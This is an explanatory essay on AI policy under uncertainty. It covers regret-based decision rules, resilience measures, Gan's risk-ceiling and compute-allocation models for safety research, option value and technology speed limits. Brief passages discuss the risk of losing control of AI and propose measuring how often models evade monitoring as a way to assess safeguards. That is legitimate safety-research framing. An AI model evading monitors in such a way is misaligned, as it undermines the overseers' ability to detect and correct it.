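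Most of the extra protection comes from more gas-fired capacity. The robust system also has slightly more nuclear power than one designed without accounting for uncertainty, even though nuclear breakdowns are among the risks it has to withstand. Whether consumers benefit overall depends on how much shortages would cost them. A factory might gladly pay 0.6 percent more for electricity to avoid losing a day's production.

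British nuclear power is a harder case because the best amount to build varies widely. *Probabilistic Identification of Technology Tipping Points in Deeply Decarbonised Energy Systems* (2026) finds two groups of scenarios. In one, nuclear output grows a great deal, to as much as 400 terawatt-hours a year, and in the other the country builds little or no nuclear power. The result depends mainly on construction costs, financing and competition from other technologies.

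A government that guarantees a large nuclear programme therefore risks paying for plants the country doesn't need, while one that refuses may miss the cheapest system. Neither choice is close to the best in both groups. But the government can also influence the outcome, because its support could make financing cheaper for the companies that build the plants. Taxpayers would then carry more of the risk, so the country wouldn't necessarily save money.

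The same study shows that a result can be stable across scenarios simply because it was built into the model. Germany stops burning coal in almost all scenarios, largely because the model includes the country's legal deadline of 2038. Similarly, if a model of AI risk assumes that testing always works, testing will appear valuable in every scenario.

### When robustness and low cost go together

A simple case with two futures shows what separates the cheap examples from the expensive ones. Suppose a measure costs k now. Compared with doing nothing, it later saves b if there is a serious danger and a smaller amount, a, if there isn't. If the chance of danger is p, the measure has the lower expected cost when

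k < (1 − p)a + pb

If k is less than a, the measure pays for itself in both futures, so it is no-regret in the strict sense and people don't need to agree on p to choose it. The Inland Empire agency was roughly in this position because it expected local supplies to be cheaper than imports anyway.

Minimax regret gives a different condition. Adopting the measure leads to a regret of k − a if the danger doesn't occur, and not adopting it leads to a regret of b − k if the danger does occur. The rule therefore selects the measure when k is less than (a + b)/2. Minimizing expected cost gives the same condition when the chance of danger is 50%.

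Suppose a measure costs 10 and its only benefit is to prevent a loss of 50 if the danger is real. Minimax regret selects it because 10 is less than 25, which is half the loss. But if there is only a 5 percent chance that the danger is real, the measure saves 2.5 on average, which is 7.5 less than it costs. The rule can also be too lax. It would reject a measure that costs 30 and prevents the same loss, even if there were an 80 percent chance that the danger was real and the measure would save 40 on average.

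The common argument that early spending saves money on later repairs is good only if the later repair is much more expensive, comes too late, or doesn't work as well. Suppose officials could wait until the danger was clear and then pay m times as much for the same protection. If p is the chance that they would need it, acting now would be cheaper on average only when p × m is greater than 1, assuming that the measure has no other benefits and that future costs aren't discounted. For example, if the late version costs three times as much, p has to be above one in three.

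The next table changes one assumption at a time in the comparison between the programme and minimal measures. It shows how likely medium or high danger would have to be for starting the programme now to have the lower expected cost:

| Assumption | Break-even chance |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 17% |
| Starting cost of 3 instead of 6 | 9% |
| Starting cost of 12 instead of 6 | 35% |
| Side benefits worth 3 in every future | 9% |
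| A late start costs 24 but works just as well | 25% |
| Later costs arrive in 30 years, with a discount rate of 3% | 42% |
| Later costs arrive in 30 years, with a discount rate of 7% | Never cheaper |

People with different forecasts can agree on a measure more easily if it has a low initial cost and side benefits. Discounting makes agreement harder if the savings are decades away. Lempert et al. (2012) examine in which scenarios hardening the Port of Los Angeles's facilities early would pass a cost-benefit test.

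### AI measures that opponents could both support

People seem most likely to agree on AI measures that help society withstand and recover from harm. For example, better defences for hospital computers would stop ordinary criminals as well as AI-assisted attacks. Such measures could be worth having even if AI never becomes especially dangerous.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic AI risks and want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major policy goal. They oppose drastic measures premised on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI, because they think these would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In the invented table, this concern corresponds to the restriction's cost of 25 when the danger is low. They would also add harms that the table leaves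 out, such as greater inequality.

People who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 can also accept resilience measures, but may doubt that these are enough. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a fast takeoff and see no need to plan for one. If they are wrong, a government that relied on resilience alone could have very little time to strengthen its institutions. Backup hospitals and power supplies help only if people survive, so the more someone fears extinction rather than a severe but survivable disaster, the less protection they should expect from resilience.

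*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes something similar for national security. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental tasks. The paper warns that countries may race to build it because they expect the winner to gain a lasting advantage over its rivals. Drawing on how the nuclear rivalry became more stable during the Cold War, Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid a strategic disaster however the technology develops, and to keep as many options open as possible.

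The strategy neither tries to win the race nor restricts the pace of progress, so people on both sides of the debate over slowing down could support it. But anyone who thinks the AI itself is the main threat would object that the strategy lets developers continue at full speed. Weapons to counter a rival's AI could also be expensive, and the rival might see them as preparation for an attack. Protecting data centres from sabotage seems easier to justify as a no-regret measure than developing a new class of weapons.

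Jackson (2026) makes the economic case for resilience in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. He thinks some accidents are inevitable because AI is spreading into systems that are already so complex and tightly connected. He therefore argues that countries should judge their AI strategies by the benefits that remain after accidents, misuse and disruption. He thinks a country that adopts advanced AI later but handles the risks better could overtake an early leader.

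Suppose one country gains 100 a year from AI and loses 40 of it to accidents, while another starts two years later, gains the same amount and loses only 15. The late starter is ahead after about seven years, before counting what it spent on resilience. The figures are invented, and the comparison assumes that the early leader can't use its advantage to hold the other back and that its accidents don't spread abroad. Jackson expects some AI incidents to spread between systems, and says resilience becomes more valuable as risks grow more severe and more contagious. But his four scenarios all lie between extreme abundance and human extinction, where resilience is most likely to be worth its cost.

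Resilience also has running costs beyond the one-off price of a plan. Mengesha, who supports more of it, points out that warning systems need steady funding, good data and specialist staff. Without them, a live system turns into an occasional check that gives no useful warning. A system that costs 1 to set up and 0.5 a year to run costs 16 over thirty years, before discounting. False alarms also damage the system's credibility and create pressure to relax its standards, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed.

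Even a measure that pays for itself in every future may leave most of the danger in place. Suppose a resilience package costs 2 now. It saves 3 on ordinary accidents and attacks if the danger from AI is low, and 10 if the danger is medium or high. Here are its results next to those of the existing options:

| Measure | Low danger | Medium danger | High danger | Expected cost, relaxed expert | Expected cost, worried expert |
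|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal measures | 0 | 30 | 100 | 4.4 | 19 |
| Resilience package | −1 | 22 | 92 | 2.7 | 15.2 |
| Standing programme | 6 | 12 | 40 | 7.2 | 11.2 |

Both experts should prefer the package to minimal measures, because it is better in every future. The relaxed expert also expects it to cost the least, but the worried expert expects it to cost 4 more than the programme, and its worst total is still 92. If they compromise by funding the package instead of the programme, the relaxed expert gets their first choice, while the worried expert gives up most of the protection against high danger. They would do better to fund the package now and argue separately about how much the programme would still save once the package is in place.

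## What does a safety guarantee cost when nobody knows how well safety research works?

How much a safety programme would save depends on how well safety research works, which nobody has measured. A government may still want to promise the public that the danger from AI will stay below a stated level. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan works out when a government could keep that promise without knowing how well the research works, and what AI users would have to give up.

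### Proposals for slowing AI development

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The AI Futures Project responded with a list of rules that the United States could adopt on its own.

The simplest option is a temporary pause on making models more capable, for example by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. A second option sets minimum shares of compute, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research. A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, so companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that misused this compute would be paying for progress it had to share with its competitors.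 A third option bars companies from using models less than nine months old to help with AI research.

The last option is a cap on risk. Each company would have to keep its risk of causing an existential catastrophe below, say, 1 percent a month, as judged by outside assessors with the same access as employees. The AI Futures Project calls this limit enormously high (US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours), but still considers a well-run version the best of the four options, because companies could move faster whenever they could show that it was safe. But the assessors might be wrong, companies would put pressure on them, and a government could use their subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked.

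Slowing down also gives rivals time. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, because China learns so much from American models. Gan therefore studies a government that promises both a risk ceiling, which caps the monthly hazard, and a deadline, under which no level of capability arrives more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed.

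Both promises have to hold at every level of safety research productivity that the regulator can't rule out. This applies the worst-case rule to a single unknown, so the lowest productivity the regulator still considers possible determines what it can promise.

### Operating a model and building a stronger one

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished between existential risks that accumulate for as long as people are exposed to them and those that come during or just after a single event. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives asteroid strikes as an example of the first kind and the creation of the first superintelligence as an example of the second.

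Gan applies this distinction to every new model. State hazard is the danger of operating a model of a given capability, which gets more chances to act against its developers' intentions the longer it is in use. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability advances, however long the advance takes. Together they give the monthly hazard, λ:

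λ = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

F is capability, which rises from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at its end. h is the state hazard per month, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and the pace is how much capability the company gains each month. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves both kinds of hazard.

As a made-up example, suppose a model has a state hazard of 0.01 a month and moving to its successor adds a step hazard of 0.05. If the successor arrives after six months, the total hazard is 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11. If it arrives after twelve, the total is 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17. Slowing down therefore helps only if researchers use the extra months to learn enough to offset the added hazard.

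This way of adding up risk comes from Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner's work on growth and existential risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes their model as one in which the hazard rises with consumption and falls when society devotes a larger share of its output to reducing risk. In Gan's model, safety research instead builds a stock of knowledge that also protects people from later AI models.

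### The shortest possible learning time

Gan uses the AI Futures Project's worked example, in which the takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Careful regulation lowers that chance to about 40 percent. Gan assumes the reduction comes from a 12-month pause at the start and sets the productivity of safety research to match. With this "fitted" productivity, a month of research at a company's usual effort removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The fitted value is only as reliable as the two risk figures used to calculate it.

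The ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. Without any safety knowledge, the most capable model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which means a 94 percent chance of catastrophe within the first month. Safety knowledge has to reduce this about 57-fold:

S ≥ ln(2.82 / 0.0492) ≈ 4.05

A company that gives safety research its usual 5 percent of compute gains about 0.086 of knowledge a month. Using all its compute would mean 20 times as much, but knowledge wouldn't grow 20 times as fast. Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from things like studying models already in use, and that the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute. Learning therefore speeds up by a factor of 0.5 + 0.5 × √20, or about 2.74, to 0.236 a month. The minimum learning time is

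4.05 / 0.236 ≈ 17.2 months

The 18-month takeoff and the 12-month deadline together allow 30 months. If research is as productive as the fitted value, the learning takes 17.2 months, so there is enough time. At half that productivity, it would take more than 34 months. If productivity is below about 0.57 of the fitted value (17.2 / 30), no rule can keep both promises, even if the company does nothing but safety research for all 30 months.

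Halving the productivity adds 17.2 months to the learning time, while making the ceiling twice as strict adds only 2.9. Officials who debate whether to allow 1 percent a month or half a percent may therefore be focusing on the less important number.

Some people may think 75 percent is far too high. Gan reruns the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent and gets the same limit of 0.57 each time, but only because the ceiling falls in proportion to the risk. If the ceiling stayed at 0.0492 and the full-speed risk were 25 percent, the same formula would give a learning time of about 10.5 months and a limit of 0.35.

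### What customers would give up

No compute is left for developing stronger models during the 17.2 months, so Gan also looks for a policy that a company could follow in practice. In the best-protected version, the company uses all its compute for safety research for 12 months, then follows the development path it would otherwise have started a year earlier. Compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so the same development work now needs an eighth of the company's compute instead of half. The other seven-eighths still go to safety research.

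This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. The threshold is higher than 0.57 mainly because the company must also offset the step hazard of its final advance, which doubles the hazard at that point. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody has found a policy that works or proved that none exists.

If the regulator can rule out values below the fitted one, the company can do less. In the cheapest version, it does only safety research for 7.5 months, then gives 21 percent of its compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety research and 39 percent to serving customers.

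| Lowest productivity the regulator can't rule out | Both promises possible? | Customer services lost over two years | Customer services lost over five years | Risk of catastrophe at that productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | – | – | – |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | – | – | – |
| 0.69 | Yes | 100% | 13% | 8% |
| 1 (the fitted value) | Yes | 52% | 4.1% | 8% |

The policy loses only 13 percent, even though customers get nothing for two and a half years, because compute and model quality grow so quickly that the first two years provide only about a fourteenth of the five-year value at full speed. With a 36-month takeoff, customers would get nothing for four of the five years, and the loss would rise to 43 percent. The version with the smaller loss would lose 6.1 percent instead of 4.1.

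The percentages measure an index of services, not company revenue. A company with no paying customers for 30 months would need somebody else to cover its costs, and the calculation doesn't include those costs.

The value of a statistical life gives a rough way to convert risk into money, which Gan doesn't do. Suppose AI services were worth as much as the whole US economy, about $85,000 per person per year. Losing 13 percent of them over five years would cost each person about $55,000. If the full-speed risk were 5 percent and the ceiling fell in proportion, the policy would leave a risk of about 0.3 percent. At $10 million per life, and assuming the catastrophe would kill everyone, that reduction is worth about $470,000 per person. The comparison leaves out people whom earlier AI medicine might have saved, and AI services could eventually be worth more than today's economy. Even so, the price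 looks acceptable by ordinary standards if safety research works about as well as it does in the scenario.

### Why a monthly ceiling says little about total risk

A company could stay at or below the ceiling every month and still be very dangerous. Thirty months at a hazard of 0.0492 add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than the 75 percent at full speed.

Even when companies keep to both the ceiling and the deadline, the risk depends on how they do it. If safety research is exactly as productive as the fitted value, the risk is 64.5 percent for a company that develops at full speed until it reaches the ceiling, then slows just enough to stay there. It is 2 percent for a company that does 12 months of safety research first and then keeps all its spare compute on safety.

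Officials who care about the total hazard should therefore cap the amount accumulated over the whole takeoff, as Gan suggests. This would directly limit the probability of catastrophe. Companies would still need enough time to learn, so the same deadline would limit how strict the cap could be.

### What better evidence is worth

Evidence that rules out research productivity between 0.69 and the fitted value would save customers about 9 percent of five-year services. The company must meet the same ceiling either way, but if regulators know that each month of research provides more protection, they can require fewer months and less compute.

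Part of that saving comes from giving up a safety margin. Suppose the true productivity equals the fitted value. A regulator without good evidence imposes the 13 percent policy, which leaves a risk of 2 percent. A better-informed regulator can impose the 4.1 percent policy, which leaves a risk of 8 percent. Both meet their guarantees, but the second has used the evidence entirely to lower the cost. It could instead have kept the stricter policy or chosen something in between.

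The evidence might also be bad news. If productivity turned out to be half the fitted value, the government would have to loosen the ceiling, allow more delay or find a way to make the final model less dangerous. It would be much better to learn this before making the promises than halfway through the takeoff.

Researchers would need to find out both how much their work reduces the hazard and how well the results carry over to stronger models. In Gan's scenario, if half the knowledge loses its value by the end of the takeoff, a company that learns first needs a research productivity of 1.07 instead of 0.69. The policy would then fail even if research productivity equaled the fitted value.

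Because no AI takeover has happened, researchers could instead measure how often models evade monitoring with and without a safeguard, then repeat the test on a stronger model. Someone would still have to judge how the evasion rate relates to the chance of losing control. Counting published papers would be easier, but it wouldn't show how well safety research works.

### When slowing down makes things worse

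If safety research achieves nothing, S stays at zero and slower development mostly adds months of state hazard. Gan models a version of the minimum compute shares in which 7.7 percent of compute goes to capability research and 25 percent to safety, which lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 30. If the safety research is useless, the chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points, from 75 percent to about 80.

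Requiring companies to do their research with older models is worse. A 21-month lag, which uses the same year of delay, raises risk by 16.8 points because it slows development most when the models are most dangerous. An early pause can reduce risk slightly even then, because compute keeps growing during the pause, so the company later passes through the dangerous stages faster.

Opponents of slowing down can fairly cite these results, but their argument requires a very pessimistic view of safety research. The minimum compute shares still lower the risk by about 15 points if safety research is a quarter as productive as the fitted estimate, but they raise it by nearly 5 points if it is a hundredth as productive.

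A risk ceiling can backfire sooner. If safety research is a quarter as productive as the fitted estimate, a company must delay by 52 months to stay under the ceiling, and its total risk rises from 75 to 95 percent because it faces a lower monthly hazard for much longer. In these comparisons, Gan adjusts the hazards so that the full-speed risk is always 75 percent. Without that adjustment, the full-speed risk at this productivity is already nearly 98 percent, and the ceiling raises it by less than a percentage point.

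If the government fixes the shares of compute, it knows the dates in advance but not the risk. If it instead caps the monthly hazard, it doesn't know how long development will take.

### Compliance and rivals

All of these results assume that companies obey and that assessors can measure the hazard accurately. Gan also assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever the rule. In practice, a company that could use only part of its compute for capability research might buy more chips to compensate, which would make development faster than the regulator intended.

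The model represents the rival only as a 12-month deadline. A real rival could speed up if it saw a chance to overtake, or it could slow down in response. The AI Futures Project thinks China might slow down if the US did, because China also wants AI to be safe. It adds that American companies could use the time to improve their security, since their most capable models would otherwise be easy to steal. The real deadline could therefore be shorter or longer than 12 months. If it were only six months, the limit on productivity would rise from 0.57 to 17.2 / 24, or about 0.72.

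In the main scenario, the danger also ends when the takeoff ends. Gan suggests that by then, highly capable AI still under human control might help keep its successors safe. If it didn't, the 8 percent in the table would be too low.

### Choosing a rule for 13 possible technologies

A government could make a more modest promise to limit what customers lose and reduce the risk as much as that limit allows. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) studies this choice with the same basic model. Its main budget lets customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth. That is 0.37 percent of services over five years, less than a tenth of the smallest loss under any of the guarantees.

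The regulator has to set the shares of compute before knowing which of 13 "safety technologies", or descriptions of how safety research works, is correct. In some, research is more or less productive than expected, its results lose value on stronger models, or the danger continues after the takeoff. In three, safety work also speeds up capability research. Gan compares 11,804 ways of dividing the compute and chooses the one with the smallest worst-case regret (minimax regret). Regret is the extra risk of catastrophe, in percentage points, compared with the best affordable division under the same technology.

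The answer depends partly on what happens to the compute that capability research no longer needs after the takeoff. Under "full redeployment", customers can use all of it immediately. They then lose a lot from a delay, so the chosen rule leaves capability research at 50 percent of compute. It raises safety research from 5 to 14.5 percent by taking compute from current services. If customers couldn't use the extra compute, the rule would cut capability research to 41 percent.

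These are some of the results under full redeployment:

| Safety technology | Risk at full speed | Risk under the chosen rule | Regret, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 75% | 58% | 0 |
| 1.5 times as productive | 51% | 31% | 0 |
| A quarter as productive | 98% | 97% | 0 |
| Danger continues after the takeoff | Nearly 100% | 99% | 0 |
| Safety work also speeds up capability research | 75% | 59% | 5.4 |
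| The same, and safety research benefits from growing compute | 59% | 36% | 5.9 |

In the ten technologies where safety work doesn't speed up capability research, regret is at most 0.15 points, whatever happens to the freed compute. The regulator can choose from the same divisions of compute in all ten, and the best division is almost the same in each.

In the other three, a fifth of the compute spent on safety also counts toward capability, an assumption the AI Futures Project also makes in its modelling. Development then finishes sooner and customers lose less, so a regulator who knew this could have required more safety research. Knowing about this side effect in advance would reduce the largest regret from 5.9 points to zero, while knowing whether safety research is weak would not reduce it at all.

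Evidence about productivity is more valuable in the first paper because the regulator there promises a ceiling and needs to know how productive research is to tell whether it can keep that promise. A regulator with a fixed budget would spend it in much the same way whether research was productive or not. Learning that research was weak might still persuade legislators to change the budget, but Gan's exercise leaves out that possibility.

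A regret of zero in the table means only that no other option on the list does better for the same money. If research is a quarter as productive as expected, the chosen rule has zero regret but still leaves a 97 percent chance of catastrophe. Mogensen and Thorstad objected to regret for this reason.

The list also leaves out better options, because every rule on it keeps the shares constant. Gan finds that a company could do more of its safety research early in the takeoff, without taking more from customers, and lower the risk to 51 percent with the fitted technology. Compared with that schedule, the chosen rule has a regret of 7 points, not the zero shown in the table. A larger budget would lower the risk further. If customers gave up 69 percent of their services during the takeoff, the best schedule Gan tested would bring the risk down to 21 percent, but a government can't use minimax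 regret to decide whether to ask that of them.

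## Is it better to act now or to wait and adapt?

Gan's regulator sets the shares of compute and never changes them. Real governments can revise a rule when they learn more, which gives them a reason to put off expensive safety measures until the danger is clearer. Waiting works only if useful information arrives in time to act on it.

### What an open choice is worth

Suppose a government must decide whether to allow a new technology that nobody can withdraw later. The technology earns 10 in its first year, and after that it is equally likely to gain 100 or lose 80. Allowing it now is worth 10 + 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80 = 20 on average. Allowing it a year later gives up the first year's 10 and is worth 10 on average, so the government should apparently go ahead now.

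But suppose the government will find out during that year which outcome is coming. It can then allow the technology only if the outcome is good, which is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, and here it is 50 − 10 = 40. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described this value in 1974 for projects that would destroy wild land. Claude Henry showed in the same year that planners who replace each uncertain outcome with its average, as in the first calculation, take irreversible steps too often.

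Waiting has option value only if useful information will emerge in the meantime and could change the decision, so option value isn't a general argument for delay.

With AI, irreversibility can be a reason either to wait or to act early. A government can't recover the money it spends training 500 inspectors if the danger never appears, so it has a reason to wait. But a developer can't recall copies of a model it has published, which is a reason to hold the technology back until people know more, or to pay for safety early. In the invented table, paying for the standing programme when it isn't needed wastes 6, while going without it when the danger is high adds 60 to the total. The second mistake is ten times as large, but the first may be far more likely.

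A pause falls somewhere in between. The government can lift it whenever it likes, but nobody gets the lost months back.

### How London plans for higher seas

In 2013 Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues, who work on water management in the Netherlands, described a way to combine early action with waiting. For each measure, planners estimate the conditions in which it would stop working, such as a sea level half a metre higher than today's. They work out which measures could take over then, and draw the possible routes from one measure to the next, like a metro map. They start with steps that keep good routes open, and agree on signposts for when to switch.

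The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012, protects London from tidal floods in this way. The agency chose to maintain and improve the existing defences first, and to keep land free for larger works, rather than build at once for the highest sea level thought possible. It monitors ten indicators, including the sea level, the condition of the flood walls and how often the Thames Barrier has to close. A 2023 update moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. The agency expects to decide on the barrier's long-term future by about 2040, so that an upgrade or replacement can be working by 2070.

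Those thirty years are the lead time. Suppose the present defences can cope with another 50 centimetres of sea-level rise, and the sea rises 1 centimetre a year. London then has 50 years before the defences fail, and 20 years to decide. If the rise speeds up to 2 centimetres a year, the defences will fail in 25 years and the city should have decided five years ago. The agency therefore needs to watch how fast the sea is rising as well as how high it is.

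Waiting can save a lot of money. At a discount rate of 3 percent, postponing a £5 billion barrier by thirty years cuts its cost to about £2.1 billion in today's terms, and London may never need one. Meanwhile, the city has to pay for monitoring and give up whatever it could have built on the land it has set aside.

### A prepared response to AI danger

A government could plan for AI in a similar way. Suppose it spends 2 now on monitoring, trained staff, legal powers and rehearsed plans, and does nothing more unless its signposts show that the danger is real. The later cost is 0 if the danger is low, 13 if it is medium and 43 if it is high. These figures include both the emergency action and the harm it comes too late to prevent. Here is this "prepared response" beside the three original measures:

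| Measure | Low danger | Medium danger | High danger | Expected cost, relaxed expert | Expected cost, worried expert | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal measures | 0 | 30 | 100 | 4.4 | 19 | 70 |
| Prepared response | 2 | 15 | 45 | 3.9 | 10.2 | 15 |
| The same, if warning comes late when danger is high | 2 | 15 | 80 | 4.6 | 13.7 | 50 |
| Standing programme | 6 | 12 | 40 | 7.2 | 11.2 | 10 |
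| Heavy restriction | 25 | 25 | 30 | 25.1 | 25.5 | 25 |

The relaxed expert previously preferred minimal measures and the worried expert preferred the programme, but both should now choose the prepared response if the warning comes in time. If q is again the chance of medium or high danger, with medium and high in the same 3 to 1 ratio, the expected cost of the prepared response is 2 + 20.5q. This is the lowest expected cost of the four options when q is between about 7 and 53 percent. The programme is still the best choice under minimax regret.

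This agreement depends on one number, the later cost when the danger is high. If the warning comes late in that future, the cost is 78 instead of 43. The prepared response then has the lowest expected cost only when q is between about 11 and 25 percent, and its largest regret rises from 15 to 50. The relaxed expert goes back to preferring minimal measures and the worried expert to preferring the programme.

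Nobody knows in advance whether the warning will be late. The relaxed expert should choose the prepared response unless the chance of a late warning in the high-danger future is above about 71 percent. For the worried expert, the threshold is about 29 percent. So people who think high danger is likely have more reason to act now than to rely on a warning.

The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues gives some idea of what early spending should fund. In the vast majority of cases, the raters thought a government couldn't use a capability in time unless it had prepared it beforehand. Existing institutions could handle part of a biological attack or a cyberattack without special preparation, but they were much less ready for loss of control over AI. Only the most severe scenarios required the ability to contain AI models and the computers and networks they run on. These results suggest candidates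 for funding, but the pilot had too few ratings to decide how to divide the money among them.

The AI company employees who signed the open letter on pacing (reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*) also wanted preparation first and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

### Speed limits for a new technology

A government that waits also has to decide how far developers may go in the meantime. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, describe two ways to learn about a technology. People can learn by doing, as they use more of it, but this may cause irreversible harm. They can also learn by waiting, while research continues and side effects come to light, but this postpones the benefits.

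An invented example shows why it matters whether people learn by doing or by waiting. A developer can run a technology at level 0, 1 or 2 for two years, and can never lower the level. There is a 70 percent chance that the technology is good, in which case it earns 10 per level each year. Otherwise it loses 20 per level each year. If people learn by doing, any use in the first year reveals whether the technology is good before the second year starts. If they learn by waiting, they find out after the first year even if nobody uses it.

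Starting at level 1 earns 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average in the first year. If the news is good, the developer moves up to level 2 and earns 20. If it is bad, the developer is stuck at level 1 and loses 20. The second year is therefore worth 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 20 = 8, for a total of 9. The last column is for a developer who gets all of the gains but bears only half of the harm:

| Level in the first year | Value to society, learning by doing | Value to society, learning by waiting | Value to the developer, learning by doing |
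|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 14 | 8 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

Society does best by starting at level 1 if people learn by doing, and at level 0 if they learn by waiting. The developer would go straight to level 2. If people learn by doing, a regulator can fix this by capping the first year at level 1 and lifting the cap if the news is good, which Koh and Sanguanmoo call an adaptive speed limit.

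In their full model, the regulator works out the path it would follow if it ran the technology itself, using only its own information. The level on that path at time t, written ℓ̄(t), becomes the cap:

penalty = 0 if the developer's level is at or below ℓ̄(t), and unlimited if it is above

The first theorem is about a regulator who doesn't know what the developer has privately learned, or how much more the developer wants to go ahead than society does. Under these conditions, no other rule, including any tax, guarantees a better worst-case result than the speed limit. This is partly because the developer may know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and then no rule can beat the regulator's own best path. It is harder to show that the speed limit never does worse than that path. A developer that stays below the cap has learned something discouraging, or wants to keep its options open in case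 it does. Because the developer cares less about harm than society does, any reason strong enough to hold it back is also strong enough for society to hold back.

The second theorem shows that the speed limit is the only rule that both offers this guarantee and remains one the regulator will want to follow later, at least when the technology has a finite number of levels. A rule that also paid developers to speed up below the cap could offer the same guarantee, but the regulator would later do better by cancelling the payments, because developers would stop sooner on bad news without them.

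Some of the assumptions fit AI poorly. The model has one developer, and the regulator can see what level the developer has reached and enforce the cap perfectly. The technology is either good or harmful, with nothing in between. The developer always knows at least as much as the regulator and is more eager to proceed.

The guarantee also covers only uncertainty about the developer. The regulator still has to start with a probability that the technology is harmful, and experts disagree about that probability. If it were 10 percent instead of 30 in the small example, society would get 28 from going straight to level 2 and only 23 from starting at level 1, so it would gain nothing from a cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should set them. They think the 2023 letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was, in hindsight, premature.

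### Does waiting teach us anything?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn only by waiting. In their model, an economy can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one, sector by sector. The new technology may turn out to cause a disaster, and some sectors that use it would then be unable to switch back. In their example, schools may be unable to give up language models even if it becomes clear that the models harm learning.

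Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is coming. In one worked example, there is initially a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes an average of 20 years to arrive. After 20 quiet years the chance that one is still coming has fallen to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. The best policy in this example is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, reaching every sector after about 40 years.

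In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, adoption should take longer if the new technology is better. When the technology's yearly growth rate is 3.8 percent instead of 2.6 percent, full adoption takes almost 60 years. The damage from a disaster grows along with the technology's power, and the model discounts the future at 4 percent a year. A permanent loss that grows by 2.6 percent a year therefore counts as 1 / (0.04 − 0.026), or about 71 times its size in the first year, while one that grows by 3.8 percent counts as 500 times. Much of the extra caution comes from that jump, so 60 years is not a forecast of how long AI adoption should take. The model also stops working if growth exceeds the discount rate, so it can't be applied to the explosive growth that some economists expect from AI.

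Acemoglu and Lensman find that companies adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They suggest barring the most dangerous uses until a disaster looks unlikely enough, and allowing the rest.

Treating a lack of visible harm as evidence of safety can be dangerous. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) describe how a developer can grow slightly more optimistic with each period that passes without harm. It becomes just confident enough to continue, even though society would want to stop if it held the same belief. This is most likely when the harm would be rare and extreme, as in a pandemic, and a fixed quota guards against it.

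*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) changes the assumption about learning and gets nearly the opposite result. If regulators learn mainly from real-world use, delay teaches them little, and faster adoption reveals harms sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if people can withdraw the technology. An earlier draft (Gans, 2024) adds that uncertainty about future rules has a downside too. It cites a study in which patents on medical implants fell by 35 percent after it became possible that product liability would be extended.

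The two-year example fits this argument fairly well. With learning by doing, level 0 is the worst place to start. If the developer could also withdraw the technology after bad news, going straight to level 2 would be worth 16 to society, slightly more than the 15 from starting at level 1. When nobody can withdraw it, however, starting at level 1 is worth 9 and going straight to level 2 is worth only 4. Gans's argument is therefore strong for something like office software, which a company can switch off if it goes wrong, but weak for harms that people can't survive or reverse, because nobody can use the lessons from those harms.

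*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that the regulator choose between releasing a system at once and running a controlled trial first. After a trial, the regulator either releases the system to everyone or withdraws it. A trial seems the natural compromise between acting now and waiting when a small one can reveal the harm. It won't help much with dangers that appear only at scale, or only in more capable models.

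### What delay costs people alive today

These models measure the harm of waiting mostly in lost output, but *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) measures it in lives. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. Bostrom therefore compares launching one to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. The paper counts only the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work.

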